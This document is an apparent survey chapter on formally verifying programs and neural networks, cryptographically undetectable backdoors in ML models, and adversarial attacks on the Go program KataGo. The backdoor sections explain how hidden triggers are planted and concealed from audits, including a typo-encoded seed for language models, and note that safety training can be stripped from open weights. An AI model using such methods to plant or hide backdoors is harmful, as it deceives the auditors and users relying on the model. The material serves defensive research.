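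The same property is easy to prove for the one-neuron version. It approves a claim when 2r + 2m − a/250 is positive, or equivalently when a is less than 500(r + m). Since r + m is at most 2, every approved amount is below 1,000.

A proof holds only for the inputs it covers. Suppose we want to prove that the system never approves a claim without documents. This is true for amounts of zero or more, and a proof restricted to those amounts would be correct. But it would miss a claim for −100, which the program approves because the amount is below the limit of 0. The neuron approves it too, with a score of 0.4.

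People usually write long proofs in a language such as Lean or Rocq, so that a small program called a kernel, rather than a person, can check every step. This suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### Why no tool can verify every program

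In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide properties like these for all programs. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

Suppose a tool could tell, for every program, whether it ever approves a claim without documents. We could then take any program P and build a new one:

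```
run P
approve = True
```

The new program approves undocumented claims only if P eventually finishes. The tool would therefore determine, for every program P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. We can still prove things about a particular program, as we just did with the four branches. Practical tools also sometimes return "unknown", accept only restricted kinds of program, or leave the difficult steps to a person or a language model.

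One pass through a neural network is a restricted case of this sort. It has a fixed number of operations and no loop that might run forever, so for many common networks a procedure can always decide whether the output stays within stated limits. In this respect a network is easier to verify than a program, but the procedure can take a very long time.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the part that controls what all other software on a computer can access. Its proof shows that the C code does what a detailed specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Very few projects could devote that much work to a proof.

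In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, into proofs. The researchers changed the claim behind each test from "on these inputs" to "on all inputs". For 239 test programs, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they could not all be tested individually.

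EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it produced about 180 million lines of Rocq. At the seL4 team's pace of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, that would take 18,000 person-years. The comparison favours Claude, since machine-written proofs are probably much longer than necessary.

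It is also generous because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel behaves as specified, while most of the new proofs establish only that a library doesn't crash. The expense program with the "blue heron" line would pass a no-crash proof even though it pays the wrong person.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that load while the program runs. Most PCs use x86 processors, which run a different binary, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the PC version. x86 is harder to model, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program.

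A proof about the binary removes the need to trust the compiler. Thompson's altered compiler adds a second password to the login program while leaving the source code clean, but an attempt to prove that the compiled program accepts no second password would fail.

Failed proofs can also reveal bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In those cases, the proof covers the repaired code.

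Proving stronger properties is also becoming practical. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A reviewer needs to read only those lines, 0.4% of the total, but a mistake in them could make the rest worthless.

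Bugs can also be in code that a verified program depends on but the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the ordinary code that Lean programs need to run.

### Replacing an aircraft's lookup table

The standard test case for verifying networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses inputs such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise either "clear of conflict", meaning its own aircraft can stay on course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB. This worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory, so they approximated the table with 45 small neural networks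 totalling less than 3 MB.

Testers had previously run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had handled every one correctly, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of two in a million on the failure rate, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the networks instead. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons that apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their tool, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. The property is false for that network if the tool finds such an input, and proved if the tool can show that none exists.

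| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for 42 | 11 hours |
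| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | Refuted for 1 | 11 hours |

Three more properties, each for a single network, took between 6 and 50 hours to prove.

The two refutations had different causes. In the last row, the network did not match the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. In the second row, the 35 networks were behaving acceptably and the property was wrong. These networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if they have just advised a turn, they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away.

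Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to certain inputs couldn't change the advice. For one of these inputs, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

The proofs cover only the networks' advice, and whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they fly. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and its safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee that the results were unaffected.

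### Why exact verification can take so long

If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive, the whole network would be a linear formula, and a standard solver could quickly decide whether any input violates the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of positive and negative inputs, far too many to try one by one.

A cleverer method could avoid the combinations, but Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it once, and that a fast method for finding violations would also solve a huge family of other hard problems, because each of them can be translated into a question about a network.

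They proved this by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can calculate this condition as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. The network then adds up the results for all n conditions. Asking whether its output can reach n is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (The full proof adds more ReLUs to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

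Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly. A programmer could write the same puzzle as an "if" statement, so proofs about code face the same difficulty. However, this is the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Reluplex often needed to try both possibilities for only about 10% of the ReLUs before it could settle the rest. Cryptographers can also deliberately make hidden behaviour hard to find, which is a separate limit on auditing.

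### Bounds instead of exact answers

A faster approach is to calculate approximate limits that the output can't exceed. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If every value in the output's range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the range may include values the network can never output.

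Consider a network with two identical neurons whose outputs are subtracted:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

with x between 0 and 1. The true answer is always 0. But interval arithmetic records only that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The smallest possible difference is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. It has forgotten that both neurons have the same input. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the range is useless.

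Later methods track how each neuron depends on the input. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so y = x − x = 0, which is exact.

It gets harder if x can lie between −1 and 1, because ReLU then has a bend in the middle. A method called CROWN encloses the bend between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the upper limit of y, we take the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

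y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the upper limit is 0.5. By symmetry, y is at least −0.5, so the range is half as wide. The improved version, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α.

If the range is still too wide, the tool splits the problem into cases. When x is negative, both neurons give 0, and when x is positive, both give x. The difference is 0 in both cases, so two easy calculations give the exact answer. But each split can double the work, so with poor bounds the tool can end up having to check the 2³⁰⁰ combinations again. The challenge is to tighten the bounds enough that few splits are necessary.

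### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems and 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool got 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, so giving no answer was much better than guessing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above. Second place went to Vibecheck, whose developers had Claude Code write it over two months.

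| Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Learned database indexes and related tasks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| Image generation for driving | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

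This is a big advance on ACAS Xu, but the table lists the problems the organisers set, and the tools don't solve all of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 10,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the table. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a network with 68 million weights but only five varying inputs leaves far fewer possibilities to cover than one that takes a whole photograph as input.

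The properties are also narrow. A typical problem is to determine whether any change to one image, up to a maximum per pixel, alters the label. A proof that none does covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented. The accuracy figures for adversarial training in the second section can't provide that guarantee. But each image needs its own proof.

Rounding is a problem here too, because many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer running it rounds. The organisers therefore ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases extremely close to the boundary could still give different results in other environments.

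### Proofs that use an explanation

The tools in VNN-COMP don't require an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether such an explanation could make proofs shorter, using tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra place multiplies the work by 64. We can do fewer checks if we understand the mechanism, which is that the model attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. We can check the first part by comparing all 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the second by checking each number once. These checks, plus limits on the effect of everything the explanation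 leaves out, prove a minimum accuracy across all lists.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. This gives interpretability researchers a demanding test, because a circuit diagram that leaves out something important will lead to a poor accuracy guarantee, even if it looks convincing.

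The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. In practice its many small effects mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up, as they do with an adversarial input. The problem gets worse as models grow.

Later studies extended the approach to other small networks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models, about three times faster than trying every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analysed the ReLU layer, which earlier explanations had treated as a black box, in a model that adds numbers on a clock face. The results are promising, but all the tasks have an exact answer that a few lines of code could calculate.

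### Properties that nobody can write down

Faster computers and better bounds help only if there is a formula to prove. For ordinary software, proofs have become easier to produce, and stating what to prove is already the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling, and that a checked proof establishes only what its specification describes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean so many different things.

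Even a programming language is hard to specify exactly. OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows the language's rules. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter agreed with the standard version of Python 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

Still, a company can usually specify at least part of what its software should do. The expense policy fits in four lines, and a messaging protocol has published security goals. Learned systems are harder to specify because people train a network when collecting examples is easier than writing the program, which Karpathy gave as an argument for them. Someone who could write a complete formula for "this photograph shows a cat" would have little need for the network. ACAS Xu is unusual because engineers already had the lookup table and trained the networks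 to imitate it.

Researchers prove properties of neural networks that they can write down, such as that an image classifier's label doesn't change when the pixels change slightly. For a language model, an auditor could write a formula for "never outputs this exact command", but proving it for every possible prompt is far beyond current tools. Even with a proof, an attacker could choose a different command that does the same damage.

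"Is honest" is much harder to write as a formula. A model is honest, roughly, if it doesn't assert things it believes to be false. We would need to define which activations count as a belief, what a sentence asserts in its context, and when the two conflict. We could instead prove something measurable, such as that the model never answers "yes" when a probe on its activations indicates "no". But that proof would only be about the probe's output, and a probe can miss a signal the model is using, as probes did in the Gaperon experiments.

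## Backdoors that no efficient audit can detect

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient auditing tool, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The first proofs appeared in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company secretly plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, and sells this service to applicants.

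### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training algorithms. The honest one outputs a model. The attacker's outputs a model and a secret key, with which the attacker can slightly change an input so that the model's answer flips. A test examines a model and either flags it or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the size of the difference

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)

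is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test that flags 90% of backdoored models also flags practically 90% of honest ones. For the Lazarus detector, the two rates differed by about 82 percentage points.

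For black-box undetectability, the test can only query the model. For white-box undetectability, it gets the complete description, including every weight.

### A signature check in any classifier

Anyone who reads the "blue heron" line in the expense program learns the password. An attacker can avoid this with digital signatures, which a private key creates and a public key checks. The altered classifier contains only the public key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. In a loan application, the signature could go in the last digits of the numbers.

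Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this backdoor is black-box undetectable for any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. The altered model differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this efficiently. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help a tester create new ones.

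White-box access helps here. An auditor who reads the weights may notice the signature check, although they still couldn't trigger it.

Further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight affects only one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weight. An owner who tried to fine-tune this network would probably become suspicious when its weights didn't change.

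### A secret direction in random weights

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower kind of model, based on random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where g·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer draws the g's and b's at random and leaves them alone. Training sets only the w's.

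An attacker chooses a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For instance, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If g·k is 1.5, adding k changes it to cos(3.2π) ≈ −0.81. The total therefore changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

An auditor who knew k could calculate g·k for each g and see the pattern immediately. The g's form narrow bands along k and follow an ordinary bell curve in directions at right angles to it, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Telling it apart from an ordinary bell curve without k is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. The theorem assumes that even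 a quantum computer can't solve all of these problems efficiently, and post-quantum encryption relies on the same kind of assumption.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an auditor had an efficient test for this backdoor. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could use them as the g's, train the rest of the model honestly and give it to the auditor. The auditor's verdict would show whether the vectors came from the bell curve or the pancakes, but we assumed nobody can efficiently tell the two apart. Publishing the training data doesn't help, because the attacker uses it exactly as an honest developer would.

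The attacker cheats only when drawing random numbers. A proof that the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data, like those described earlier, would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The customer could supply these numbers, or both sides could generate them together.

The theorem holds for any data and for most ways of training the w's. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for one layer of random ReLU neurons, under a different assumption. They leave open whether either backdoor would survive if training also adjusted the random layer, as it does in most modern networks.

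This backdoor is less useful to the attacker than the signature check. The key k is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the backdoor also gives the attacker no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs.

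### A working version in Python

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that building this backdoor takes only Python and two standard numerical libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, and the backdoor key changed ten of those inputs. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time on ordinary data, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

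Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the answers, while a random fake key flipped 48.9%, about what chance would produce. The key failed on some inputs because the values of g·k weren't close enough to half-integers. With the tolerance reduced from 0.1 to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of the answers.

They then ran six statistical tests on the original version. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detection. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.

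| What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the random weights follow a bell curve (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 |
| The same question with another method (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 |
| Directions in which the weights vary unusually (Marchenko–Pastur) | None found |
| Distribution of the model's scores | p = 0.081 |
| How often the model gives each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Distribution of the model's confidence | p = 0.306 |

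No test detected the backdoor. The results were similar with the smaller tolerance and when the key changed 8% to 50% of the inputs.

This is good evidence that the backdoor is easy to build, but weak evidence that it is hard to detect, because none of the six tests was designed to search for the hidden bands. The tests also found no differences between two clean models, which suggests that they don't raise false alarms but not that they would detect a real difference. Collins and colleagues add that the hardness assumption concerns large problems and may not hold at the sizes they used, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for small numbers.

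They also didn't test auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. In practice, an operator who logs inputs might notice the same change in many unrelated ones.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to ordinary neural networks, provided honest developers obfuscate their networks. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The proof depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input.

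The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations.
2. They add a check that runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a longer number that looks random. If the result matches a stored number, the circuit gives the attacker's answer.
3. They obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network.

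An honest developer takes the first and last steps but adds no check.

No efficient test can tell the backdoored circuit from the honest one. If the stored number were replaced with a truly random one, no efficient test could detect the change. If the seed has 128 bits and the stored number has 256, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. A random number is almost certainly not among them, so no input would ever pass the check. The circuit with the random number would then behave exactly like the honest one, and the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient test can distinguish those two.

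For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the seed in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest encoding it in typos, where a correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words. Correcting the spelling before the prompt reaches the model would stop this, though Kalavasis and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around such defences.

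They call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues describe this type of obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. The condition on honest developers is also a serious limitation, because if it isn't met, an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones and a customer could refuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the condition by saying that companies want to protect their models, much as Microsoft distributes Office without its source code.

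Two papers from 2026 extend these backdoors to deeper networks without obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. It requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, and finding such a pair without the key would require breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. A test for the backdoor could still do slightly better than guessing, by up to roughly √(m/n), which is about 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, ignoring smaller factors.

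In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two common types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoors are undetectable.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the auditor can examine | Why it stays hidden |
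|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Answers only | Nobody can forge signatures |
| Gaussian pancakes | One layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated check | Networks whose honest versions are also obfuscated | Weights | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Compressing first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Proved without a hardness assumption |
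| Latent direction | ResNet and Vision Transformer | Weights | Conjecture |

### Whether code is any safer

Obfuscated code can hide a backdoor as well as a neural network can. Kalavasis and colleagues convert a network into a logical circuit, which is essentially a program, plant the backdoor there, and then convert the circuit back into a network.

A company that buys the expense program can insist on readable source code and reject anything obfuscated, so a reviewer would see a signature check. A company that buys a trained network cannot make the same demand, because the network never had readable source code.

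Readable code doesn't always reveal a backdoor, though. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that was once a US standard. Its algorithm was public, but whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the output. As with the random features, the suspicious part was a set of numbers whose origin nobody could check. In both cases, the remedy is to require evidence of how the numbers were chosen.

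### What the theorems say about ordinary backdoors

The theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but not that typical ones are. Backdoors made by poisoning data or editing weights often leave traces, and the scanners described earlier found many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up its effects. None of the theorems covers a language model whose developer trained every layer in the usual way and released the weights without obfuscation.

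The theorems rule out an efficient test that could determine, for every model from an untrusted developer, whether it has a backdoor. They also limit how well anyone can certify that a model is robust to adversarial inputs. Even if an honest training method produced models with no adversarial inputs, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce models that look the same but have an adversarial input close to every normal input. A formal verification tool could distinguish the backdoored models from the honest ones given unlimited time, but not efficiently in every case.

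### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing backdoors that nobody can detect to washing your hands without checking for germs first. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

Their method builds on an old way to correct unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours but gives the wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three answers is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final one is right at least 55% of the time. If we repeat this with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. The method doesn't rely on the program's direct answer for x + y, so a planted error there does no harm.

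The same idea works for a model that should follow a straight line. Suppose the right answer is 3x + 2 and an attacker has planted a wrong answer at x = 10. The defender evaluates the model at x = 4 and x = 7 instead, gets 14 and 23, and extends the line to x = 10, which gives the right answer, 32. If the model has many inputs, the defender picks random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats the procedure and takes the median.

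Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this method removes the effect of any backdoor, up to a small error, if the model is accurate on average and the true answers are close to a linear function. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few samples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. However, the method magnifies ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. They have similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

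These functions are much simpler than the tasks for which people usually buy large networks, and the proofs don't cover those tasks.

A more general defence is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who expects this defence can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs.

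### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise its trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, and how inputs are distributed.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
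4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide the backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs is easy to catch in a simple class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. It is 1 for rules of the form "approve if the amount is below a limit", because such rules can approve or refuse any single amount, but none can approve 600 and refuse 400.

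The defender learns a new function from samples of the suspect model's answers and checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input, then repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can therefore also be defended efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues proved, again assuming secure obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits.

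Defending can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, about one in a billion reaches a given leaf after 30 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most about one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a leaf this deep in either the original or the altered tree. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to reach one in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree. The defender therefore only has to count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

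A coverage tool similarly flags program branches that almost never run. A neural network has no leaves to count, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for circuits with very few layers.

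## Repairing a learned behaviour

A good patch for a fault in a model fixes the reported case and its variants, so that rewording the input doesn't bring the fault back. It leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. It also needs to survive later training, because developers keep fine-tuning their models and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight one.

In the expense program, deleting the "blue heron" line does all of this. Code patches can fail too, for example when a programmer blocks one dangerous input and overlooks a similar one. But a reviewer can read the patched code and work out what it still lets through.

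### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most thorough repair is to correct the training data and train again. AuditBench did this when some of its models wrote the user's replies. It worked, but the cause was known and only the fine-tuning had to be repeated.

Retraining a model to repair a fault that comes from pretraining could take months. Zingg and colleagues think a robust patch for a language model would probably require retraining. Retraining also replaces every weight, so a developer has to test everything again, including behaviour that was fine before. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining a model to make it more secure can make it worse on ordinary inputs.

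Fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour is much cheaper and disturbs less of the model's other behaviour. But it teaches the model what to do on inputs like the examples, so a fault may remain on other inputs, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did after safety training. Fine-tuning is also easy to reverse. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training.

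### The weakness in KataGo

Go programs offer an unusually fair test of repair because they play far better than people, the rules are exact, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by completely surrounding it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second network only to beat KataGo, not to play well. It soon learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, or looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

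The researchers fixed this with ordinary code, adding a rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. The patched program can't lose this way, and it was nearly as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used search.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games even with ten million steps per move. The attacker loses to amateurs, and human experts can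 learn its method and use it to beat several other Go programs.

The rules of Go define exactly when passing is safe, so a programmer could write the condition down, but the cyclic attack has no such condition. People can easily teach a beginner to watch out for the attack, but KataGo evaluates groups of stones with its network, so its developers had to change what the network had learned.

### Three attempts to repair it

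Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games (0.08% at first, a few tenths of a percent later) started from hand-made positions that showed the attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A transformer shouldn't have the weakness if the convolutional design caused it.

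| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
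| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, but the two that used adversarial training did stop the attacks they had trained on. KataGo never lost to the original cyclic attacker after training on the hand-made positions. In the nine-round experiment, each new version quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. The training didn't carry over to slightly different rings, which look much the same to a person.

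Adversarial training also made new attacks harder to find, but it did not rule them out. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the version of KataGo it attacked, but its progress stalled. It hardly ever won once KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to win at that level.

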